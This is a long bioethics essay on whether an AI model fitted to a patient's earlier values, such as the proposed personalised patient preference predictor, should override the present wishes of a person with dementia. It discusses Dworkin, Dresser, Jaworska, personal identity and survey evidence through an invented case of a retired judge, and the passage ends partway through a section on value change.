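# When an AI Trained on a Person's Values Should Outweigh That Person's Current Judgement

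## The question and the notions it needs

When illness takes away a person's ability to make decisions, someone else has to make them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked that ability when a key medical decision was due. Relatives and doctors usually try to work out what the person wanted while their judgement was sound, and act on it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving part of this work to a large language model fitted to one patient's own writing and choices, called the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. The P4 is the medical version of a personal model, meaning an AI model adapted to one person's words, choices and stated values to predict or make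 that person's decisions.

A personal model is trained on data from a person's life up to a certain point, its training date. After that date, she may fall ill, lose her memory or change her mind, and then ask for something the model predicts she would have rejected. A human or machine must then choose between the prediction and the request. The delegate is whoever makes that choice, and the principal is the person they choose for. The principal's earlier values are what she cared about while she could still decide for herself. Her present wishes are what she now says, wants or shows by her behaviour.

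### An invented case

Ruth, an invented example, is a retired judge. At 70, in good health, she has a personal model made from her letters, long interviews and her answers to dilemmas. She says more than once in the interviews that a life in which she could not follow an argument would not be worth prolonging. She never writes formal instructions about her care.

Ruth is 78 and has moderate dementia. She likes her lunch, the radio and her visitors, and she seems content. Then she gets pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably cure it, and she asks for them. Given the facts of her condition, the model predicts that she would have refused them.

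In one variant of the story, there is no pneumonia, and Ruth at 78 wants to give most of her savings to a new friend. The model predicts that she would have thought this reckless. In the other variant, Ruth is 74 and her mind is as good as ever, but she has adopted a religion that doesn't appear in the model's data, and it has changed her views on illness and death.

Ruth's model is somewhat ahead of the published work. It uses sources of data that Earp and colleagues listed in 2024: a person's writing, her answers to questions about hypothetical treatment, and experiments that make her trade one value off against another. But in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. Another team had built a predictor using different machine-learning methods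 and reported promising early results.

### Capacity

Whether anyone may overrule Ruth depends first on her decision-making capacity. Most assessors understand this as four abilities, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum distilled from United States case law in the 1990s, a history that *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* recounts:

- Understanding: the person can grasp the relevant facts, such as what the illness is, what the options are, and what each risks and offers.
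- Appreciation: she can recognise that those facts apply to her.
- Reasoning: she can compare the options and weigh their consequences.
- Expressing a choice: she can communicate a decision, and do so consistently.

Understanding is easily confused with appreciation, which means believing that the facts apply to oneself. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* illustrates the difference with a drug trial. Someone who understands randomisation can liken it to flipping a coin, while someone who appreciates it can add that she herself might get the placebo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives another example, based on a real case. An elderly woman with dementia can repeat back to her surgeons that her feet are gangrenous and that she may die unless they amputate, but she does not believe it and talks about what she will do once her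 feet have healed.

The bar for each ability is deliberately modest, since a test that most healthy adults would fail is no use for sorting people. Some theorists want appreciation to include a sense of what a future state would feel like from the inside. The trouble, as the encyclopedia entry points out, is that most people are bad at forecasting their own feelings, so the demand would disqualify a great many of them. (The same weakness presumably affected Ruth at 70, when she pronounced on what life with dementia would be worth.)

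In the pneumonia case, Ruth can express a choice. She asks for the medicine, and an hour later she asks again. She can also say that her chest is bad. But she cannot remember the explanation for more than a few minutes, or compare an early death from pneumonia with further years of dementia. Suppose her doctor concludes that she lacks capacity for this decision.

Assessors now judge capacity for one decision at one time, so a person can lack it for a hard choice and have it for an easy one. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* gives the example of someone who can consent to a single interview about her day centre but not to a randomised trial. Capacity can also change over time in the same person. A drug may make her drowsy for a few hours, or a strange room may confuse her, so clinicians should assess her under the most favourable conditions they can arrange. A diagnosis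 of dementia does not by itself show that a person lacks capacity, and nor do unusual values. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may have all four abilities in full. So Ruth's conversion at 74 is not evidence against her capacity, however odd it looks to people who knew her on the bench.

The four abilities come in degrees, but the assessor must answer yes or no because someone has to have the final say. If the answer is no, Ruth loses only the final say. Her wishes still bear on what is good for her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that those who care for her must at least consider them.

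### The usual order of standards

Once Ruth lacks capacity, another person, often a relative, decides for her as her surrogate. The surrogate can base the decision on three things, which the orthodox view in medical ethics and law ranks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes this view as follows.

1. If there is an advance directive, follow it. This is an instruction that a person gives with capacity for a time when she has lost it. Some directives only name the surrogate. Others, often called living wills, say what to do, for instance to stop prolonging life in a persistent vegetative state.
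2. If there is none, use substituted judgment: decide as the person would have decided in the present circumstances if she had capacity, going by what is known of her past choices and values.
3. If too little is known for that, or if the person never had capacity, use the best-interests standard: choose what is best for her now.

The reasoning behind the ranking starts with people who have capacity. Doctors must respect their decisions, even ones that look unwise, because respect for autonomy comes before other people's views of what is good for them. The orthodox view holds that this priority continues after a person loses capacity. Ruth can no longer decide, but her surrogate can still honour her as someone who once did, by reconstructing the decision she would have made. On that view, a surrogate turns to best interests only when there is too little evidence to reconstruct that decision.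 Surrogates have traditionally read "best interests" generically, as comfort, freedom from pain and recovery of function, partly because they mostly used it when they knew little about the patient. The concept doesn't require this generic reading, and a surrogate who asked what was best for Ruth in particular would notice how much she enjoys her days.

The ranking is not universal. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in advance care planning, describes a country where the law does not require doctors to follow advance care plans or appointed proxies when deciding about resuscitation. Doctors there are legally expected to consider the patient's best interests in every decision.

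Where the ranking does hold, a personal model belongs at its middle step. Funer and Hempeler place the P4 there, among the methods for working out presumed preferences and below anything the patient deliberately laid down. Ruth left no directive, so the model's prediction is the leading candidate for guiding her care. But the best-interests standard applies when information about the person's values runs out, and a language model will return an answer whether or not its data contain anything relevant. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that when the data contain nothing relevant, the output will sound plausible but rest, at best, on patterns in the wider population. A surrogate who took every output at face value would never reach the question of what is best for Ruth now.

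### Accuracy and authority

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, distinguish two parts of substituted judgment. The first is a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity. The second is the normative claim that the right choice is the one she would have made.

The counterfactual question is indefinite in two ways. First, it may be unclear what the person would decide. If Ruth regained full clarity for ten minutes, she would learn that she has pneumonia, that she will slip back into dementia whether or not she recovers, and that she has been happy living with it. She might judge by what she thought at 70, or she might change her mind on learning that she has been happy. Her letters cannot record her reaction to something she had not yet learned. Second, the question leaves open whether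 to aim at the person's actual choice or at her deeper values. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an injection that served everything she cared about. Earp and colleagues, answering a critic in their 2026 paper, say that the P4 should aim at the treatment that fits the person's deeper values, not the choice she would actually have made. A model built to predict the actual choice could differ from theirs on the same patient, and each could still be accurate about its own target.

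Still, once the target is fixed, a delegate's judgement about it can be right or wrong, or at least better or worse supported by evidence. The accuracy question is whether the delegate correctly identifies what the principal valued and what she would have chosen. This question applies to relatives as much as to models, and in hypothetical tests relatives misjudge the patient's preference about a third of the time. The authority question is whether those earlier values should still determine the decision.

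Progress on one question does not settle the other. If Ruth had a model that reproduced exactly what she would have said at 70 to any question, her doctor would know for certain that the younger Ruth would have refused the antibiotics. The doctor would still have to decide whether to withhold them from a woman who is asking for them. If philosophers had instead proved that earlier values always govern, a poor model would still be a poor guide to those values, and the doctor would do better to ignore it.

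Published arguments about personal models are easier to assess once it is clear whether they concern a model's accuracy or its authority. Marchegiani's objection is entirely about accuracy. *Advance Directives*, an article on dementia, is about authority. It describes a debate that usually pits respect for the patient's autonomy against care for her welfare, and suggests that surrogates should ask what is authentic to her instead. Other remarks involve both. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that a model may capture a person's preferences about future health conditions and yet miss the preferences of the future person. The paper presents this as a limit on prediction, but whether it is one depends on whose preferences the model ought to predict. Earp and colleagues intend their model to predict the values a patient held when last autonomous, and by that standard Ruth's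 wish to live, at 78, does not show that the model made a mistake. They do advise asking incapacitated patients about their current attitudes, for two reasons. The answers may be clues to what the patient used to think, which is a matter of accuracy, and they may deserve consideration in their own right, which is a matter of authority.

The model may also miss Ruth's "last autonomous" values, because its data stop at 70 and she may well have kept her capacity until 75 or 76. If she converted at 74 and developed dementia afterwards, the model would be faithful to values she had already given up while she still had capacity.

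### Four situations

How much difficulty the two questions cause a delegate depends on the principal's state. She may be unable to express any wish. She may have wishes but no capacity, or only borderline capacity for the decision at hand. Or she may have full capacity and changed values.

When a patient can't express anything, the main question is whether the delegate predicts her wishes accurately. In *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?*, McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) imagined a program that people could formally appoint to decide for them. In their example, a woman is in a coma after a car crash, with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. The program predicts with 94% confidence that she would want artificial feeding, partly because she had described herself as strongly religious and 97% of such users wanted life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. The inference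 is open to doubt, and relatives may dispute it, but it doesn't override any present wish of the patient's.

Full capacity with changed values is simpler still in principle. Ruth at 74 decides for herself, and the model is out of date. But her wishes differ from the model's predictions, just as they do at 78, when she has dementia, so the mismatch alone doesn't show whether her values have changed or her capacity has declined. The danger is that a delegate who treats disagreement with the model as a sign of incapacity will judge anyone whose values have changed to be incapable.

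Ruth's capacity to decide on the gift to her new friend would be borderline if on good mornings she could name the sum and say what she would have left to live on, but on bad mornings she could not. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar middle group among children, who have some ability to decide but not enough for full capacity. Their wishes count, but adults may override them, with more reason when the choice is complex, grave or irreversible, and with less when overriding it would take force or cause lasting distress. The weight of a wish could in theory rise smoothly with the person's ability to decide, but borderline cases are hard because the verdict is yes or no, so a slight difference in how Ruth does on the day moves the whole decision from her to someone else. A mistaken verdict wrongs her either way, because she may lose her savings to a choice she could not really make,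 or lose control of money she can still manage. Unlike a child, she has a long record of adult values, so a finding of incapacity immediately makes the model's prediction relevant.

When Ruth has pneumonia, she has a clear wish but lacks capacity. The usual order of standards points towards refusing treatment. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives explains that lawyers first developed the top two standards in that order for patients who had lost consciousness, and who therefore could not have interests that differed from those of their former selves. In dementia, by contrast, a person's concerns shrink as the disease advances, and new ones can come to dominate what remains. Ruth no longer minds that she cannot follow an argument, but she cares about lunch and visitors, and she would like to get better. To act on the model's prediction, her doctor would have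 to give more weight to the concern she has lost than to the ones she has now.

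## Earlier values against present interests

The best-known argument for withholding antibiotics in a case like Ruth's comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He held that a person's decisions about her care, made while she had capacity, should still govern after she loses it to dementia, even if she now pleads for the opposite. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) based this view on respect for autonomy. His book *Life's Dominion* (1993) added an argument from the person's own good and introduced the patient whom most later writers discuss.

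That patient is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. As *Advance Directives* retells the story, she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked his readers to imagine that years earlier, with full capacity, Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she ever developed dementia. He concluded that if she then fell dangerously ill, her doctors should let her die. Ruth is in almost the same position, except that she left no directive, which matters a great deal on Dworkin's theory.

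### The argument from autonomy

Doctors let a competent patient refuse a transfusion that would save his life. One explanation is that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. Dworkin called this the evidentiary view and rejected it, because autonomy also covers choices that the chooser himself thinks are bad for him. A smoker who wishes he didn't smoke may go on smoking, and a patient may turn down treatment he needs so that somebody else can have it. Dworkin preferred what he called the integrity view: respect for autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own character and convictions, whether or not they use that ability well. The rest of the argument goes like this:

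1. What happens to a person after she loses capacity affects the character of her whole life, so control over her life includes deciding about it in advance.
2. A later wish cancels such a decision only if she still has the capacity for autonomy when she forms the wish.
3. A person with serious dementia has lost that capacity.
4. She is still the person who made the decision.
5. So her earlier decision stands, whatever she wants now.

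Dworkin called this lasting authority precedent autonomy. He granted that many people would be outraged if a doctor let a pleading patient die because of an old document, and that the doctor might have good reasons to treat her anyway. But he thought a doctor who acted on those reasons would violate her autonomy.

Dworkin told two versions of a story about a Jehovah's Witness to show that only a competent change of mind cancels an earlier decision. In both, the man has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. In the first version, the accident that makes him need blood also deranges him, and he then asks for a transfusion. If he gets it, he will recover his wits and be appalled. Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. In the second version, the man is of sound mind, finds that he wants to live, and begs for the blood, though everyone is confident that he will be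 appalled tomorrow. Dworkin would give it to him. Since regret is expected in both versions, Dworkin concludes that the man's capacity explains the different verdicts.

The comparison shows that future regret alone doesn't justify refusing a plea, but it doesn't show that incapacity alone does. The deranged man lacks capacity and will also regret the transfusion when he recovers, and perhaps withholding the blood is justified only when both conditions hold. Testing this requires a patient who lacks capacity and will never regret the treatment. Margo is such a patient, but people disagree about her case. Dworkin says that the man's later horror matters only as confirmation that he never changed his mind while competent. Someone who thinks the horror matters in itself can explain both verdicts just as well, and would add that Ruth will never be horrified at having had antibiotics.

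Dworkin also has in mind a broader capacity than the one Ruth's doctor assessed. He means a general ability to see particular decisions in the context of a life organised around coherent convictions. A person with mild dementia still has this ability if her choices are fairly stable and fit her former character, but a person whose choices systematically contradict one another has lost it. Ruth's inability to weigh up this one treatment therefore doesn't settle whether her earlier values govern. Her dementia is moderate, and she could still have the general ability or have lost it.

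Dworkin tentatively suggests that choices breaking radically with the values of a person's previous life are another sign of lost capacity. A delegate should be wary of this sign, because it would make any sharp conflict between earlier values and present wishes a reason to follow the earlier values. Ruth's religious conversion at 74 would also count as evidence that she had lost capacity. A delegate needs some test other than the size of the change to tell whether a person has lost a value or revised it.

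Even if Ruth has lost capacity in the broad sense, the argument from autonomy doesn't support withholding the antibiotics, because Dworkin insisted that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind. He mentions a family who persuaded a judge to end a patient's treatment by describing how much the patient had enjoyed physical activity. In Dworkin's view, such evidence cannot establish precedent autonomy, however well a refusal would fit the patient's character. Autonomy lets only the person herself construct her life, even if others think they know which life would be most consistent.

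A personal model's prediction is a more systematic version of that family's testimony. Ruth's remark in the interviews about a life not worth prolonging comes close to a decision, but she never decided to refuse antibiotics or considered what should happen if she asked for them. On Dworkin's terms, the model's prediction can therefore only be evidence about what is good for her. He also suggested that it may be misleading to treat substituted judgment and best interests as independent tests. If so, the middle step where Funer and Hempeler place the P4 would no longer be separate.

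### The argument from welfare

A prediction counts for more in the argument from *Life's Dominion*. Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest in that book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives illustrates. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as enjoying a game. They end when the enjoyment does, so there is no point in giving an adult the dolls she loved at six. Critical interests are interests in having what one cares about come true, whether or not one experiences it. A parent has a critical interest in her child doing well. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has one in its preservation, and his friends can still look after it for his sake after he dies.

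Dworkin thought that critical interests matter more, and that acting in someone's best interests means acting on them. He thought Margo could not form new ones, because she could no longer think about how her life was going as a whole, but that she kept her old ones for as long as she lived, even though she had forgotten them. So a contented stretch of dementia could make her life worse, and letting her die could be kind. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he held that ignoring her directive would be the greater cruelty.

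This reasoning doesn't require a signed directive, because interviews, letters and a model fitted to them are also evidence of a person's critical interests. If the model correctly infers that Ruth cared above all about being able to think, the argument implies that antibiotics would be bad for her, however much she now enjoys everyday pleasures such as lunch.

The example of the boat supports less than Dworkin needs, however. It makes it plausible that people can serve an interest after its owner has stopped thinking about it. But the sailor is dead and loses nothing when others keep his boat in good repair, while withholding antibiotics would deprive Ruth of the years she has left. Even if her old interest in a life of the mind still counts for something, Dworkin needs a separate argument that it outweighs her interest in staying alive.

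### The present patient and the limits of foresight

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, has argued for the later patient's interests since 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, her early argument was that a surrogate decides how to manage a patient's life from now on, and no decision made today can improve the past. Past interests that nobody can now fulfil are regrettable, but they give the surrogate no reason to sacrifice the interests the patient has today. Dworkin uses the boat example to answer that critical interests are not confined to the past, because people can still satisfy them.

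*Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. Ruth fits this description well. Someone who shares Dresser's view would give her the antibiotics, but might decide differently if the treatment were painful or if Ruth were frightened most of the time.

Dresser, in *Advance Care Planning*, gives three reasons to limit directives about dementia: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are poor at predicting the quality of life with dementia, and the directives could harm people living with the condition. The potential harm has grown because directives may now refuse feeding by mouth or request life-ending drugs, as well as refuse life-sustaining treatment. Dresser sees a risk of discrimination against the later self, who needs the same kind of protection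 as people with disabilities.

Dworkin had already conceded much of the point about prediction. He wrote that people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered, and that the evidentiary view therefore gives very weak support for honouring their earlier choices. He thought this did not undermine the integrity view, because someone who writes a directive is judging what kind of life she wants to have led, not forecasting how she will feel.

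Whether that reply works depends on the person's reasons. If Ruth at 70 refused treatment in advance because she expected to be terrified and lonely, her judgement about the shape of her life rested on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. But if she thought it unfitting to live on without being able to follow an argument, whether or not she was happy, her contentment at 78 would not undercut that reason. Her remark in the interviews sounds more like the second reason, though nobody asked her whether being content would make a difference.

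### Values that survive the loss of capacity

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepted most of Dworkin's framework but challenged one premise in each of his arguments. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she denied that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests, and she questioned what his autonomy argument assumes about them. Her own account, which she sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on one's values in a complicated world, which requires memory and planning. Dworkin had treated these as a single ability.

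Alzheimer's disease often damages the ability to plan before the ability to value. A woman in the middle stages may be too confused to arrange a visit to her daughter and still care deeply about her family. She may once have valued independence above everything, and so have opposed any treatment that would prolong her life with the disease. If she no longer cares about independence but does care about her family, her present values give her a strong interest in living. Dworkin would set that interest aside because she cannot run her own life. Jaworska would give it priority, because she thinks autonomy depends most on the values a decision starts from, and a surrogate can supply the planning.

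This gives authority to values but not to every passing desire, so people need a way to tell the two apart in practice. *Advance Directives* lists three marks of valuing from Jaworska's work. When people value something, they think they are right to value it, their sense of self-worth is tied to it, and its importance to them doesn't depend on their own experiences. One patient Jaworska discusses, from a study by Steven Sabat, took part in Alzheimer's research and explained that she could have said no but wanted to help herself and others.

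By these criteria, Ruth's liking for lunch is only a desire. If she simply enjoys her visitors' company, that is an experience. But if she worries when one of them looks ill, or is ashamed of having forgotten a birthday, she probably values these people, and Jaworska's account then supports giving her the antibiotics. Her doctor would have to talk to her and watch her to find this out, since the model's data stop at age 70.

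*Advance Directives* gives a possible defence of Dworkin, that these values are not really hers. If a hallucinogenic drug made someone express values at odds with her whole character, nobody would hold her to them afterwards, and dementia alters the mind too. But the drug case differs from dementia in the same way as the case of the deranged Jehovah's Witness, because the drug wears off and she can then disown what she said. In dementia, no later recovery gives anyone the standing to call Ruth's affection for her visitors a symptom.

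The article then rejects the standard of authenticity behind the reply. Illness, family tragedy and world events disrupt people's plans for their lives, and people drop commitments they once thought essential to who they were. A life of overall integrity is therefore too much to require before counting someone's preferences as genuine. The article adapts the philosopher John Christman's view that a preference is authentic if the person is not alienated from it. It concludes that Margo has an authentic preference to live, and that doctors should overrule her directive when a painless treatment would save her life. Giving Ruth a course of antibiotics is close to that simple case.

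Others set the bar lower still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Seana Shiffrin thinks a key point of autonomy is to control one's own experience by making choices, which anyone who can form a preference and act on it can do. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that people with dementia have some right to present autonomy because it gives them a sense of liberty. Ruth, who keeps asking for the medicine, easily meets this standard. Defenders of Dworkin can accept that such control is worth protecting and still hold that choices expressing a person's values matter far more. But they would then need to answer Jaworska about patients who still have values.

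Jaworska also argues, in work she describes in the encyclopedia entry, that some interests are strong enough to prevail even when the patient can no longer value anything. A weak earlier preference to die, because family relations are tiresome, for example, should give way to a later patient's substantial interest in living. More controversially, she thinks a serious earlier preference should sometimes give way too. A period of senility at the end can do only so much damage to an otherwise successful life story, while the patient's survival is at stake, and she has an interest in it now. Someone who thinks an ending can spoil a whole life, as Ruth at 70 might well have, will not accept this weighing.

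### Whether the later patient is the same person

Everything so far has assumed that Ruth, who has dementia at 78, is the same person she was at 70. If she is somebody else, the younger woman's values have no more claim over her than a stranger's. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he admitted that many of his conclusions would fail if it does not.

The objection draws on the theory that psychological links make someone the same person over time. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the best-known modern statement of this theory, distinguishes two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Ruth at 78 has few direct links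 with Ruth at 70. But her decline was gradual, and on most days she was much as she had been the day before, so the chain may never have broken. A critic who says that the younger Ruth no longer exists therefore has to claim more than that she has changed enormously.

Defenders of directives make the simpler point that a change of personality is not a change of identity. Grief or a stroke can make someone almost unrecognisable to her friends without turning her into a new person. In the version of the story where Ruth wants to give away her savings, everybody assumes that the savings are still hers. If she were a new person, she would have no obvious title to the money, and the daughter at her bedside would be visiting a stranger. These practices show how much the objection would overturn, but they don't prove that the psychological theory is false, since law and custom might have good reasons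 to identify a person by her body.

Even if the objection is right, its consequence depends on whether the later patient is still a person, in the philosophical sense of a being with certain higher mental capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's position that letting someone else run her affairs would violate her rights if she is a person. If she is not, they hold that the earlier person has something like a property right in her, comparable to the right to decide what happens to one's own corpse. That comparison is hard to accept when the patient is conscious and enjoys the radio.

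In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, Buchanan takes what he calls a compromise position. He argues that permanent unconsciousness and neurological dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person, so there is no new person whose life could weigh against the earlier person's wishes. The philosopher David DeGrazia warns against drawing conclusions about identity from this. Someone who loses the properties of a person ceases to exist only if human beings are essentially persons, and they may instead be essentially something simpler, such as conscious minds.

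The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that a person who develops dementia remains the same individual, but argues that the special concern people have for their own past and future should weaken as the psychological connections weaken. He gives the example of a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and who, in the earliest stages of Alzheimer's disease, thinks that living on with dementia would be worse than ceasing to exist. By his reasoning, she and the later patient have only a weak interest in what happens to each other. He still sides with the earlier woman, because hers is the longer, rational and more unified part of the life.

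Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects to McMahan that if thin connections reduce how much the earlier self should care about the later one, they also reduce the authority of what she decided. The objection has force, although McMahan could answer that the quality of the earlier life gives its wishes weight regardless of the connections. DeGrazia instead tries to restore the bond by making it stronger when the earlier person saw the later stage as a true part of her own story. Oddly, this seems to mean that the more completely someone like Ruth disowns her future with dementia, the weaker her claim to govern it becomes.

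Earlier wishes might also have authority even if the psychological theory is true and the person who had capacity is not the same person as the one who has lost it. Jecker, in *Advance Care Planning*, proposes that this authority sometimes comes from a special relationship between the two. But people in special relationships usually have duties as well as powers, and someone in roughly the position of Ruth's guardian could not refuse medicine for her simply because they disapproved of the life she was leading.

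The identity objection settles Ruth's case only if she is a new person. She should then have the antibiotics, and even a flawless model of the woman at 70 would be a model of somebody else. If she is the same person, the question remains how much her earlier values count against her present ones.

### What people choose for themselves and for others

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, tested how ordinary people judge such cases. They recruited 1,506 Americans online and excluded 61 for failing attention checks, leaving 1,445 aged 18 to 51. Each participant decided for either their future self, a real best friend, or a stranger called Robin.

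Participants first read that people can lose substantial cognitive abilities and then develop a physical illness that is fatal if untreated but may be curable. Those deciding for themselves or a friend chose whether that person should have treatment, while Robin's earlier preference was randomly assigned. Participants then watched a thirty-second time-lapse film of nature that represented the passing years. In the second part of the story, the person was in their 70s, had Alzheimer's disease and generally failed to recognise relatives. They now had the fatal illness and wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. The person appeared generally happy if they now wanted treatment and depressed if they now refused it. Half the participants read an emphatic version of the later wish, and half read a milder one.

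The table shows how many participants followed the later wish. Ruth's case corresponds to the first column of figures.

| Person deciding for | Earlier refusal, later request for treatment | Earlier request for treatment, later refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

In every condition, most participants followed the later wish, contrary to the traditional view in bioethics and law. They did so less often for themselves than for a best friend or a stranger. The results for the friend and the stranger were similar, so the gap had little to do with closeness. Toomey and colleagues had predicted that the gap would appear only when the later wish was emphatic, but it did not depend on the wording. They warn that surrogates may underestimate how often a patient would have wanted her earlier preference to prevail.

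The figures for participants deciding for themselves bear on Dworkin and Dresser. These participants had stated their refusal minutes before, yet 59% chose treatment once they had read that their future self would be happy and would ask for it. Either they thought the later wish should count, or the description of a contented patient changed their minds. In both cases, their general refusal was a poor record of what they wanted in this situation. The other 41% held to their refusal, so Dworkin's concern for people who want to bind their later selves applies to real people.

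The participants also judged whether the patient was still their "true self", or who they are deep down. Among participants whose story had the patient first refuse treatment and later request it, 75% thought the true self persisted when the patient was a stranger and 70% when it was a friend, but only 51% when it was themselves. Those who thought it persisted were more likely to choose treatment. This is nearly the opposite of the philosophers' identity objection, according to which a break between the two selves would free the later self from the earlier one's wishes. The participants seem to have thought the patient was entitled to change her mind because her true self persisted. However, the "true self" is a looser notion than numerical identity, and the correlation doesn't show which judgement produced the other.

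The design also allows other explanations. Mood varied with the later wish, so participants may have been responding to happiness as much as to the request. The study randomly assigned the earlier preference only for the stranger, so people who refused treatment for themselves may have differed in other ways from people who wanted it. The earlier wish was never in writing, and nobody in the sample was old. A survey also cannot show which choice is right, since a majority may be wrong about what it owes to people with dementia.

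In a nationally representative survey about hospitalised older adults, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) varied whether the patient had dementia, which Toomey and colleagues did not. Respondents were much less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment for patients with dementia, and more likely to ignore a patient's preference for such treatment. Toomey and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show that surrogates in general lean towards keeping patients with dementia alive. Surrogates may defer to a patient whom a vignette describes as cheerful, yet still undervalue life with dementia when they know only the patient's name and diagnosis.

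### What a more detailed model would change

A living will is usually short. Margo's imagined directive covered "dementia" without distinguishing mild from severe, or a course of antibiotics from months on a ventilator. A model made from long interviews could make these distinctions, and it could offer a prediction where the person left no instruction. It could also record the person's reasons. If Ruth refused treatment because she feared misery, her contentment removes that reason, but it doesn't if she objected to living without her intellect. Much of the criticism that directives are vague, silent or thoughtless is about missing information like this, some of which a personal model could supply.

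Foresight would also improve if the interviewer described the hard case in advance. The interviewer could have told Ruth at 70 that many people with dementia enjoy their days, that she might be one of them, and that she might ask for treatment. If she had then said that her doctors should withhold it anyway, she would have made something close to the actual decision that Dworkin required. But the authority would come from her answer, which a recording or a written note would preserve as well as a model could. If nobody asked her, better inference makes the prediction of her answer more reliable but doesn't make it her decision.

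A more detailed model of Ruth's earlier values does not answer the arguments for treating her now. Dresser's argument rests on the life Ruth can still enjoy, Jaworska's on what she still cares about, and Shiffrin's on her ability to choose. None of these arguments depends on doubt about what Ruth thought at 70. A detailed model may even put Ruth at a greater disadvantage, because it can produce articulate reasons for refusal at any length, in something like her old voice, while she can only ask for the medicine again.

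## Losing a value and changing one's mind

At 70, Ruth thought that life was not worth prolonging if she could no longer follow an argument. At 78, she asks for antibiotics and seems untroubled by the arguments she can't follow. She may have reconsidered her old view and found it too severe. Or her disease may have left her unable to grasp it, though she never gave it up. Nobody would hold a healthy woman to a view she has given up, but it is much less obvious that a value stops counting because illness has put it out of reach. Ruth would make the same request in either case, and her model would predict the same refusal, so neither shows which happened.

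### Whether people with dementia adapt

Nurses and relatives often say that a contented patient has adapted to her illness. Researchers who study quality of life call one form of adaptation a response shift, which means that a person evaluates her own quality of life differently because her way of judging it has changed. Jongsma (2016), in *The implausibility of response shifts in dementia patients*, sets out three changes that can produce one:

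- Recalibration: her internal standard moves. A patient who rated yesterday's pain ten out of ten feels something worse today and decides that yesterday's was only an eight.
- Reprioritisation: she ranks her values in a new order.
- Reconceptualisation: she comes to mean something different by a good quality of life.

Jongsma retells the story of a woman with bone cancer who told her doctor that she would want euthanasia if she could no longer walk. Once she was in a wheelchair, she said life still had value, but that she would want to die if she became incontinent or bedridden. When both happened, she insisted she was not ready for euthanasia. If people with dementia change in the same way, doctors should follow their present wishes, just as they would hers.

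Jongsma, a medical ethicist, denies that they do. Her example is Frank, a once powerful politician who despised dependence and now lives in a nursing home. When people ask him how he likes it, he nods and smiles. Earlier in the illness, the old Frank would come back for a few minutes at a time, throw away his medication and boss everyone around. To recalibrate, Frank would have to compare his present life with his old standard, which he probably can't do any more. To rank independence lower, he would have to still be capable of caring about it. Which of his concerns survive depends on the damage to his brain, so their survival doesn't show that he puts them first.

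She also argues that nobody could detect a response shift in someone like Frank, because it is a change in self-evaluation and he can't report one. If so, his contentment doesn't prove that he has adapted, but her argument isn't evidence that he hasn't. Even when patients can describe their experience, the evidence is hard to interpret. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that the researchers in ten of them acknowledged other possible explanations, such as faulty recall or trouble putting feelings into words. Brain damage doesn't rule out a response shift either, since *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* lists cerebral haemorrhage and head injury among the events that can lead to one.

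Jongsma's argument about what a response shift requires is better, though it applies more to Frank than to Ruth. Frank barely reacts to his doctor's questions, whereas Ruth asks for medicine, chats to her visitors, and might have something to say about her old convictions if anybody raised them.

### From choosing to answerability

Jongsma (2020) named this contrast in *Losing Rather than Choosing*. According to *The problem of value change* (2024), she holds that others should not respect value changes caused by dementia, because the patient did not choose them. In 2016 she was more cautious, concluding that doctors should neither follow new wishes blindly nor put old directives aside. She said they should find out whether temporary fear or confusion explains the change, then weigh how important the value is and what is at stake.

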